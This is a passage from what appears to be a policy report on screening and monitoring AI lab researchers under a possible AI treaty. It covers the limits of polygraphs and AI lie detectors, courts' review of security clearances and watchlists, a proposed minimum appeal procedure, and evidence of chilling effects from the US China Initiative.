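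The problem remains when examiners ask about a known event, if they test everyone who might be responsible. In September 2026, US investigators gave polygraphs to roughly 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff to find out who was leaking to journalists (Loving 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). If one of them was the leaker and the examiners used the low threshold, about eight innocent people would have failed. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, warns against the certainty that such tests seem to offer (2026, *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*). A private company could not lawfully have tested all 50 without grounds to suspect each one.

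### What happened at the weapons laboratories

The Energy Department's predecessor screened its staff with polygraphs until 1953, when it stopped because false accusations were hurting morale and recruitment. The department started again in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping defense information.

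The first round of tests covered about 800 people. Congress then expanded the program twice, after which it could have covered more than 20,000. AIP's *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000) reports that the second expansion forbade the energy secretary to consider a laboratory's "scientific vitality" when granting exemptions. President Clinton signed the bill but called the polygraph requirements counterproductive for national security.

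The scientists' main objection was that the test didn't work. The Sandia group also warned that polygraph testing would drive away talented staff and discourage applicants, and that officials who trusted it might neglect better security. An expert panel for the House intelligence committee, which supported polygraphs, still found "very negative" attitudes among laboratory staff in 2000. The panel thought scientists were especially hard to persuade because they are used to precise and reliable methods. AI researchers would probably react similarly, since many of them work with error rates every day.

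There is less evidence that people actually left. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), Senator Pete Domenici said many employees had told him they were unsure about staying in national security work. Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, knew of a couple of people who had changed jobs within the department's laboratories and offices to avoid a test, but saw no sign that the workforce had become inadequate. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither includes a count of resignations.

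The department at first proposed to keep the program unchanged despite the council's review. McSlarrow then recommended cutting mandatory screening to about 4,500 people, with random tests for some others. In 2006 the department stopped routinely screening people without a specific cause, such as signs of undisclosed foreign ties or another agency's requirement, though it kept some random tests. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. Its policy was that nobody should lose access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

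### Deterrence and confessions

McSlarrow accepted much of the council's criticism but argued that polygraphs were still useful. He said other agencies' screening had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and led employees to admit passing on secrets or planning to spy. He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which may be wrong but is worth checking. He also pointed out that agencies still use background checks, even though those miss spies too.

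The National Research Council agreed that polygraphs might deter people and prompt confessions, but it had little evidence of how often. Its committee found no scientific evidence of deterrence, and members disagreed about whether polygraphs deterred anyone. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the committee, told senators that officials had described many confessions but had not given the committee written records it could assess. The council also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inactive machine they believe is working.

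Both benefits therefore depend on people believing that the test works. This makes it a weak basis for screening AI researchers, because they can read the council's report. Officials may also trust the test too much. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was a CIA officer spying for Moscow.

Defenders of polygraphs have a stronger case when they limit the tests to a few people with the most sensitive access and treat the results only as leads. The Energy Department moved toward this approach, and a government could do the same for the 40 people in the San Francisco office who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards. The tests might lead someone to confess, but the government could not safely assume that those who passed were honest.

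### AI lie detectors and the EU ban

Newer systems use AI to look for signs of lying in people's faces, voices or words. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), critics argue that such methods lack scientific backing and will compound the errors of existing tests. In a 2025 study of short interrogations by the communication researchers David Markowitz and Timothy Levine, AI models recognized about 86 percent of lies but only about 20 percent of true statements. A screening tool with the same error rate would accuse roughly 8,000 of the 9,990 innocent researchers.

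The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 would still apply to an American employer that used AI to detect lies, because it defines a lie detector to include voice stress analyzers and any similar device used to judge someone's honesty. Massachusetts has its own ban, and in 2024 a federal judge there let a job applicant sue the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews that AI had allegedly analyzed for signs of integrity. The parties later settled.

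Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so it would not cover software that only analyzes a researcher's written answers.

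Software that infers lying from signs of fear would probably be inferring an emotion, so the Paris office would take a large risk by using it in interviews. A supplier might argue that lying is not an emotion. The act gives this argument some support, because it lists polygraphs separately, as high-risk AI when police or border officials use them.

The safety exception would not help the lab protect its models, because the guidelines say it covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. A government could argue that a ban on dangerous AI research protects lives. It would then have to show that the software was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult without good evidence that the software can detect lies. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so a French intelligence service could use one where the lab could not. The AI Act does not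 cover the London office, but in 2022 the UK's data protection regulator warned companies that emotion-analysis technology was immature and might discriminate.

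## Giving researchers a way to challenge decisions

A researcher who fails a polygraph, shares a name with a suspect or opens the wrong file may lose access to a model before anyone asks her to explain. How she can challenge that decision depends on who made it. If the San Francisco lab acted on its own, the Constitution gives her no right to a hearing. If a federal agency acted, she may have that right, but US courts are reluctant to overrule the government about whom to trust with secrets. A European agency would usually owe her more of an explanation. There may be no court that can hear a claim against an international verification body.

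### Why US courts rarely review clearance decisions

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions missing from his job application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had misread the form and had not had a drinking problem for three years. The Navy stood by its decision and dismissed him because every job at the base was sensitive.

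Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988) allowed the board to check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to deny him one. Officials who decide on a clearance predict what someone might do under pressure. The Court thought outsiders without security expertise could not reasonably judge such a prediction or decide how much risk was acceptable.

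Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* to claim much broader powers. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) argues that the case was originally a dispute about what Congress intended in a statute. The Supreme Court wrote in its opinion that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore write court review into an AI monitoring law.

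Without such a provision, even a claim of discrimination may fail. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraphs, then dismissed him because his job required one. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit held in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* that *Egan* prevented judges from considering any of these claims. According to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium article, the ruling leaves more than two million Americans open to politically motivated discrimination. The ruling is especially worrying because polygraphs make errors, and an innocent person who fails one may have no judge to complain to.

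### What Webster v. Doe left open

In 1982 an electronics technician at the CIA told a security officer that he was gay. A polygraph examiner concluded that he was telling the truth when he denied giving secrets to his partners. The CIA dismissed him as a security threat anyway and would not explain what the threat was.

The law let the CIA's director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a dismissed technician could not dispute the director's view of what was advisable, but could argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The Court allowed the constitutional challenge because Congress had not clearly barred such claims. The trial judge could limit how much the CIA had to reveal. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a decision could not be both unreviewable and open to constitutional review.

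Appeals courts have since narrowed this opening for clearances, as in Lee's case, but judges may still examine the method officials used. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the revocation. No agency had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk, so Ali said the court was not reviewing a security judgment. He found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for his work and denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

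The government appealed, and in May its lawyer told the appeals court that judges could not review a clearance revocation even if the president had acted because of the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it accepts that argument, a researcher with a clearance would have little protection beyond the government's internal appeals.

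### Appealing inside the government

Those internal appeals give applicants more protection than the court cases suggest. Under a 1995 executive order, an agency that refuses or revokes a clearance must normally explain why in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, most of them from outside the security field. An agency head can deny any of these procedures by certifying that allowing it would damage national security.

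Employees of defense contractors can also have a hearing before an administrative judge at the Pentagon's Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. They can call witnesses and question most of those who testify against them. If they lose, they can ask an appeal board to look for legal or factual errors. The hearing still favors the government, because doubts count against the applicant, as they did in the original decision.

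The timing of a dismissal matters as much as the right to appeal it. The Navy dismissed Egan before its own appeals board had ruled on his clearance. An AI lab could avoid this by suspending a researcher's access to model weights while keeping her on full pay until the appeal ends.

Agencies sometimes refuse to hear an appeal. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court upheld an order in favor of intelligence officers dismissed over their diversity-related assignments. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

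### Researchers who never sought a clearance

*Egan* should not extend automatically to private researchers. The decision rests on the president's authority over the government's own secrets, and a private lab's training methods are not government secrets unless officials classify them. Judges in a private researcher's case would also often be deciding whether she did what she is accused of, which they do routinely, rather than predicting whether she will betray her country, which they may be poorly placed to do.

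The closest precedent concerns William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who managed a private company that made equipment for the armed forces. The government revoked his clearance, the company dismissed him, and he could not find other work in his field. He had not seen much of the evidence against him or questioned the people who supplied it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized revoking a clearance without these safeguards. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' employees hearings.

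Two years after *Greene*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Rachel Brawner, a cook whom the Navy had barred from a weapons factory without a hearing. Her employer ran the cafeteria there and offered her a job elsewhere. By contrast, the Court described Greene as an engineer on private property whom the government had kept from following his profession. A researcher banned from all frontier AI work would be in Greene's position, while one kept out of a single government project would be closer to Brawner's.

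The government's No Fly List is a more recent comparison, and the people on it never asked officials to trust them with anything. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the government had violated the rights of 13 people by refusing to tell them whether they were on the list, or why. The government then agreed that it would tell Americans who filed complaints if they were on the list and, where possible, give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019.

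Judges might still defer to the government if it argued that AI models were a national security matter. A divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But that case concerned what the government buys, whereas a ban on a researcher would restrict whom private companies may employ. A law requiring clearances for all frontier AI work would be a greater danger, because it would give the government a strong argument for applying *Egan* to the whole profession.

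### Seeing and correcting data in Europe

A researcher in Paris could begin a challenge without a lawyer. Under the GDPR she can ask her lab or the French office what data it holds about her, where the data came from and who has received it. The office must normally answer within a month, though it can take two more for a complex request. If she disputes an entry's accuracy, she can have the office stop most uses of it while it checks. It must then correct any mistake and tell everyone it sent the entry to, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

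If the office refuses, she can complain free of charge to the French regulator, the CNIL, or sue. She can also take the regulator to court if it rejects her complaint or gives her no update for three months.

If software flags a researcher, she also has a right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used the data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much to disclose.

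These rights are weaker when intelligence services hold the file. In France, a special panel of the highest administrative court can read such files, but the person concerned cannot. In 2017 the panel ordered the defense ministry to delete data it had held unlawfully. The person who complained learned that the ministry had held data unlawfully, but not what the data was.

### Secret evidence and special advocates

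ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for 15 years with his British wife and their eight children. After he traveled to Algeria in 2005, the British government refused to let him return, saying he was a threat to public security. A special immigration court rejected his appeal and gave most of its reasons in a secret judgment.

In *ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a government may withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, but that a judge must check this claim. The person must still learn the essence of the grounds against him. A researcher would need to hear something like "we believe you helped run an undeclared experiment in April", rather than just "we have security concerns", even if the source stayed secret.

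In British cases like ZZ's, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person, but generally cannot discuss the case with him after reading it. Special advocates can persuade judges to release more material and find mistakes. In 2006, one working on two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport.

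Many of the sharpest critics of secret hearings have been special advocates themselves. When ministers proposed extending the hearings to ordinary civil cases, dozens of special advocates called the procedure inherently unfair. An advocate may read that her client met a suspect on a certain day but be unable to ask the client where he was. Parliament extended the hearings in 2013 despite these objections.

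The right to know the essence of the case is weaker in some employment disputes. Kashif Tariq, a British immigration officer, lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he sued for discrimination. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that he had no absolute right to a summary of the secret evidence. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled 10–7 against a Czech defense official who had lost his clearance without learning why. The court ruled this way mainly because independent Czech judges had read the whole file. He still had more protection than Egan, whose file no outside body could reassess.

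### Suing the verification body

International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no member state can control them through its judges. A researcher wrongly listed by the verification body could sue the French office that acted on the list, but probably not the body itself.

*Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) concerned two British programmers whom outside companies had placed at the European Space Agency in Darmstadt. When their work ended, they asked a German court to declare that they were the agency's employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts dismissed the case. The European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the men's right to a court. A key factor was whether they had a reasonable alternative to the German courts, and they could have tried the agency's independent appeals board.

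A verification body with no appeals board would give European courts a reason to reject its immunity, but they might still uphold it. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld the United Nations' immunity from claims over the Srebrenica massacre, even though the victims' families had no other way to seek a remedy. Researchers might face the same obstacle if the UN Security Council created the verification body. American courts can hear some claims over an international organization's commercial activities, but keeping a list of suspects is not commercial.

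An organization with legal immunity can still give people a way to complain, as Interpol, the international police organization, does. People can ask an independent commission whether Interpol holds data on them and request that the data be corrected or deleted. The commission's rules give it four months to decide requests to see data and nine months to decide requests to correct or delete it, and its decisions bind Interpol. Nine months would be too long for a researcher who could not work in the meantime.

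### The Kadi cases and a treaty list

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU copied the listing into its own law and froze his assets. Kadi denied the accusation, but he had seen no evidence for it and could not appeal to the committee himself.

In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The judges said that an EU law had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out a UN decision, though they did not claim any power over the UN itself. The EU had to tell Kadi its reasons for the freeze and give him a chance to answer. It then sent him a short summary, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

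Kadi sued again and won in 2013. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one reason for a listing has a solid enough factual basis. Most of the reasons in the summary Kadi received were specific enough to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence for them. The UN had already removed him from its list in 2012, after a review by its ombudsperson. It had created that office partly in response to such cases.

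France could not treat a list of suspected AI treaty violators as proof of wrongdoing. Suppose the treaty's verification body listed a researcher because of a Chinese intelligence report, and the treaty required members to cut off her access to large computing clusters. If she sued, a court would expect French officials to produce evidence. If China refused to share any, France would probably have to lift the restriction and might then breach the treaty. The treaty could prevent this by letting members suspend a listing until they receive evidence that their judges can examine.

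A routine register of a lab's staff would need less procedure, because being listed doesn't imply wrongdoing. Letting researchers see and correct their entries would usually be enough.

### A minimum procedure

The table lists what a researcher should receive when she loses access to her work because of an accusation. The rulings most strongly support the first three steps, while the others rest more on legislation.

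| Step | Minimum | Main support | When security may justify less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter when the restriction starts | *Kadi*, No Fly List ruling | A judge may delay it for a fixed period |
| Summary of reasons | The alleged act and its approximate date | *ZZ*, *Kadi* | Officials may withhold sources and methods |
| Independent decision-maker | Someone outside the office that accused her, who can read the whole file | *Waite and Kennedy*, *Kadi* | A special advocate may see what she cannot |
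| Deadline | A decision within 30 days, or her access returns | GDPR time limits, as a model | A judge may extend it on specific evidence |
| Correction | Every recipient corrects or deletes its copy | GDPR | Officials may keep a sealed record of the error |
| Compensation | Lost pay and other proven harm | GDPR | None |

Officials have good reasons to give less notice. A violator who knew about an investigation could delete logs or warn colleagues. A detailed summary could identify a whistleblower if only three people had attended the meeting it described. Even answering researchers who ask whether they are under investigation is risky, because if officials always reassure those who aren't, anyone who gets no answer can infer that they are.

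These reasons support delaying notice and wording it carefully, but not keeping the decision secret permanently. In *Kadi*, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU need not warn someone before freezing his money, because he could move it first. The EU still had to give him reasons soon afterward. An AI office could likewise investigate in secret and notify the researcher when it blocked her access. If even a short summary would expose a source, the office should have to find other evidence or lift the restriction.

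A deadline matters because officials may defend a mistake for years. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco's airport in January 2005. A court did not rule that her listing was a mistake until 2014, after a trial.

US law is weaker on compensation. The credit agency TransUnion used to compare customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after TransUnion wrongly flagged him. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, but in 2021 the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages for the false flags, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A researcher whose false flag stayed in an agency's files might therefore get nothing in federal court.

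### Correcting one mistaken match

Suppose a whistleblower tells the verification body that someone named Zhang Wei supervised an undeclared training run in Shenzhen in April. Nearly 300,000 people in China have that name. The Paris office employs a researcher named Wei Zhang, and the body's software flags her. The register omits birth dates to protect privacy, so the software cannot distinguish the two people.

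On day 1 the body sends the flag only to the French office. An official there should compare it with the lab's badge records, which show Wei at work in Paris throughout April. That check would resolve the flag in an afternoon. But suppose the official worries that Wei might copy the model weights and has the lab block her access before checking the records.

On day 2 the office tells Wei by letter that it has matched her name with someone who allegedly supervised an undeclared run in Shenzhen in April. The letter doesn't mention the whistleblower. She keeps her salary, and her manager learns only that her access is under review. On day 5 her lawyer sends the badge records and a copy of her passport.

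An independent reviewer reads the full report on day 9 and sees that the whistleblower described a man in his fifties, while Wei is a 31-year-old woman. The reviewer clears her, the lab restores her access the next day, and the French office tells the verification body to delete the flag. By day 20, the body confirms that it and everyone who received the flag have deleted it. The office also records that Wei's register number does not belong to the Shenzhen suspect, so that the software won't flag her again next month.

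Wei missed a deadline during her eight days without access and lost a €3,000 bonus. She can claim it from the French office, which blocked her access without checking the badge records. If the verification body had caused the loss, its immunity would probably prevent her from suing it in a French court, so the treaty would need a fund to pay such claims.

In San Francisco, her rights would depend on who had made the match. If a background-check company had made it, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would generally give the company 30 days to investigate her complaint. If the lab had matched the names itself and blocked her access without any government pressure, it might not have to give her a reason at all.

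## Measuring the effect on open research and recruitment

A researcher who expects any appeal to be slow or secret may turn down a job at a monitored lab or decline to work with a foreign co-author. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance or punishment. An AI agreement is meant to discourage restricted research, so by its own standards the harm comes when researchers also give up lawful work, such as research on making AI safer.

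Nobody could yet have measured this effect under an AI monitoring treaty. The closest evidence concerns US-based scientists with ties to China, whom the US government began investigating in large numbers in 2018.

### How to detect a chilling effect

Scientists leave no record of the papers they decided not to write. Researchers can survey them, but frightened scientists are more likely to answer, and many who say they might emigrate never do. Publication and migration records show what people did, but not why. If American scientists wrote fewer papers with Chinese colleagues in 2020, the reason may have been fear of investigators or laboratory closures during the pandemic.

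A comparison group can rule out some of the other explanations. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. He compared them with articles on less sensitive subjects, which would also have lost readers if people had been using Wikipedia less.

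Most studies of scientists use a version of this called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after a crackdown, citations fall by 25 percent for scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 15 percent for those with European co-authors. Researchers using this method would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the crackdown. That is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so careful researchers check whether they did in earlier years.

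### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. On a web page defending the program, the Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of trade secret cases had some link to China. These figures support the claim that China was the main offender, but they partly reflect where prosecutors were looking.

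Many of the cases had little to do with espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 by late 2021, and only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) also uses the total of 77. Almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese descent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that prosecutors charged about two dozen academics. Prosecutors most often accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations when applying for federal grants.

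The results were poor even in cases about theft. By September 2021, the government had won four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 prosecutions for economic espionage and trade-secret theft outside universities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Some of those cases may still have been open, so the final conviction rate could have been higher.

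The best-known academic case was against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom federal agents arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, according to Thomas (2022), *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, prosecutors concluded they could not sustain the charges, and a judge dismissed them. The government did win some cases against academics. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment program.

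The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, but that grouping cases under the China Initiative label had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for conduct linked to China. He put his own division in charge of supervising academic cases and told prosecutors to consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive anyone. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be less likely to face charges.

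The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to create a successor to the program, but the Senate did not act on it. In a 2025 report on the department's budget, the House Appropriations Committee asked the department to restore the program. As of early December 2026, the program does not appear to have formally returned.

Individual prosecutions continue. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed charges against three Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan, whom prosecutors had accused of helping to smuggle biological samples. FDD (2026), a think tank that favors a hard line on China, reported that the researchers' lawyers said Chinese officials had negotiated the outcome with the Justice Department. It warned that the dismissal could set a dangerous precedent.

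### What scientists told a survey

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities, most of them faculty members. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, while Chen's case collapsed and the initiative ended. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023.

About 72 percent of respondents said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and about 65 percent worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. About 61 percent of all respondents had thought about leaving the United States, yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

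These percentages probably overstate the fear among Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which ran the survey, was founded in response to Chen's arrest. It recruited respondents through its members and 11 professional and alumni associations, so scientists who already felt threatened were more likely to hear about the survey and answer it. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both biases would exaggerate the harm, but note that two other surveys had similar results.

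The survey also has no earlier baseline, so it cannot show how many of these people were already anxious in 2017. Their worries extended beyond the government. Among the reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 percent chose investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence. Outside work, 83 percent had experienced insults in the previous year.

In another survey, conducted in 2021, Lee and Li asked 1,949 researchers at leading US universities about their actions as well as their feelings, according to *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Their most common reason, given by 61 percent of them, was to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. The 16 percent is a much smaller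 share than the 65 percent who told Xie and colleagues they were worried, and it is a better guide to how much research stopped.

### Research output after the NIH investigations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018, when its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs.

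*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output in PubMed, a database of medical research, fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second. Citations to that work fell by about 10 percent.

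The number of papers hardly changed, but they were cited less. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them. Either would matter, but only a decline in quality would mean that the investigations had damaged the research itself.

Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the first group, they would have made up fewer than one in 160 of its members. Lost grants alone therefore do not easily explain a 10 percent drop in the group's citations. The decline was also no smaller at universities without a publicly known investigation, as one would expect if scientists were reacting to news about other people.

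The comparison's main weakness is that the two groups were quite different from the start. Scientists with Chinese co-authors had more than three times as many citations as the others, so a shock that hit prominent scientists hardest could look like an effect of the investigations. Jia and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them more alike and got similar results. The groups had also followed similar trends before 2018 and began to diverge in 2019, before the pandemic.

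Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the effect might work. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Others could legally have kept working with Chinese colleagues, but felt that any paperwork mistake might bring an investigation. Several changed research topics because they had depended on students or equipment in China.

Chinese science suffered as well. Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 percent relative to the second, and its papers in top journals by about 9 percent. An AI agreement should try to avoid this kind of damage, because verification would work better if American and Chinese researchers still knew one another's work.

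### Who left and who never came

Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to Stanford SCCEI, a research center that summarized the published version of Xie and colleagues' study. The study counted a scientist as having left when the addresses on her papers changed from an American institution to a foreign one.

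The 75 percent figure doesn't show how many would have left anyway. An earlier draft of the study puts the number who moved to China at 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves therefore grew 49 percent in the three years before the initiative and 40 percent in the three years after it. The published figure counts departures to every country, so the two are not directly comparable, but the draft's numbers are a good reason not to attribute the whole increase to the initiative.

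The method would also work badly for AI companies, which publish little of their research. An engineer who left a San Francisco lab for one in Beijing might never appear in the data.

Flynn and colleagues studied younger people and used a comparison group. From 129,223 online CVs, they found that ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than other students to enter a US doctoral program from 2016 onward. About 24 percent of all students in the sample went to the United States, so this was a 15 percent drop. The drop was 5.7 points for those who had studied at the best universities. Chinese graduates of US programs also became about 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

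Many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China, which makes it less likely that improvements in Chinese universities explain the drop. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the tensions kept about 5,760 Chinese students from entering US doctoral programs between 2016 and 2019. The estimate is based on CVs that academics chose to post on a website, so it may not hold for students in general.

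### Investigations, visas, pay and politics

The decline in students that Flynn and colleagues found began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, which suggests that the initiative did not start it. Donald Trump was then campaigning for president and describing China as an enemy. Applications and enrollment fell more in Republican-leaning states, although federal investigators and visa rules were the same everywhere. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students that could explain the decline. Even scientists who were probably Chinese American, or who had no professional ties to China, became less productive.

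Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding more to perceived hostility than to any formal policy. This is compatible with the NIH study because the two studies measured different decisions. A student in Shanghai choosing a country might react to an election campaign, while a professor in Boston choosing a co-author might react to a letter from her funder.

More recent departures are even harder to interpret. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for jobs in China this year. But in 2025 the Trump administration cut research funding and imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, blames funding cuts, layoffs and green card denials for several well-known departures. Kai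 Chen, who worked on ChatGPT, moved to Canada after the government refused her a green card. China also offers returning scientists prestige and generous budgets.

ICAS's *Coming Home* reports on a recent survey of Chinese students in US science and engineering programs. They were roughly split between planning to stay and planning to return, compared with 87 percent who stayed a decade earlier. But a plan to return may change if a student gets a good job offer, and ICAS says US policy is only part of the explanation.

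These studies measured fear of prosecution and of a hostile public, which probably deter researchers much more than a routine staff list would. None measured the effect of an employer logging someone's code or an official recording her change of job. Polygraph testing at the weapons laboratories is closer to monitoring, but the evidence from it consists of complaints about morale, with no count of resignations. The studies of Chinese-origin scientists are therefore best read as a warning about what could happen if monitoring looked like suspicion of one ethnic group.

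### What is known about AI researchers

American AI labs rely heavily on researchers from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The labs do not publish their own figures.

Diana Gehlhaus of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told a workshop in July 2024 that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent (National Academies, *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone*, 2025). The falling U.S. share does not mean that researchers left, because China could have trained and kept more of its own.

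Estimates of where Chinese-educated researchers work conflict. Just Security, citing MacroPolo's talent tracker, says they made up 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 and that 72 percent of them work at US institutions. If so, fewer than 11 percent of all authors could be Chinese-educated people working in China. Few researchers educated elsewhere work there, so this is hard to reconcile with Gehlhaus's figure of 28 percent for China two years earlier.

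Tracking the same people over time shows more clearly whether they leave. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. Most had therefore stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and several rounds of export controls. Prominent exceptions include Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now runs an AI institute at Peking University. But the greater risk may be the one Flynn and colleagues found, that talented students never come.

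The effects may differ between private employers and universities. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that US–China tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. An employee whose visa depends on her job may respond to suspicion by trying to look indispensable. A lab that judged the effects of its monitoring only by output could therefore miss how frightened its staff were.

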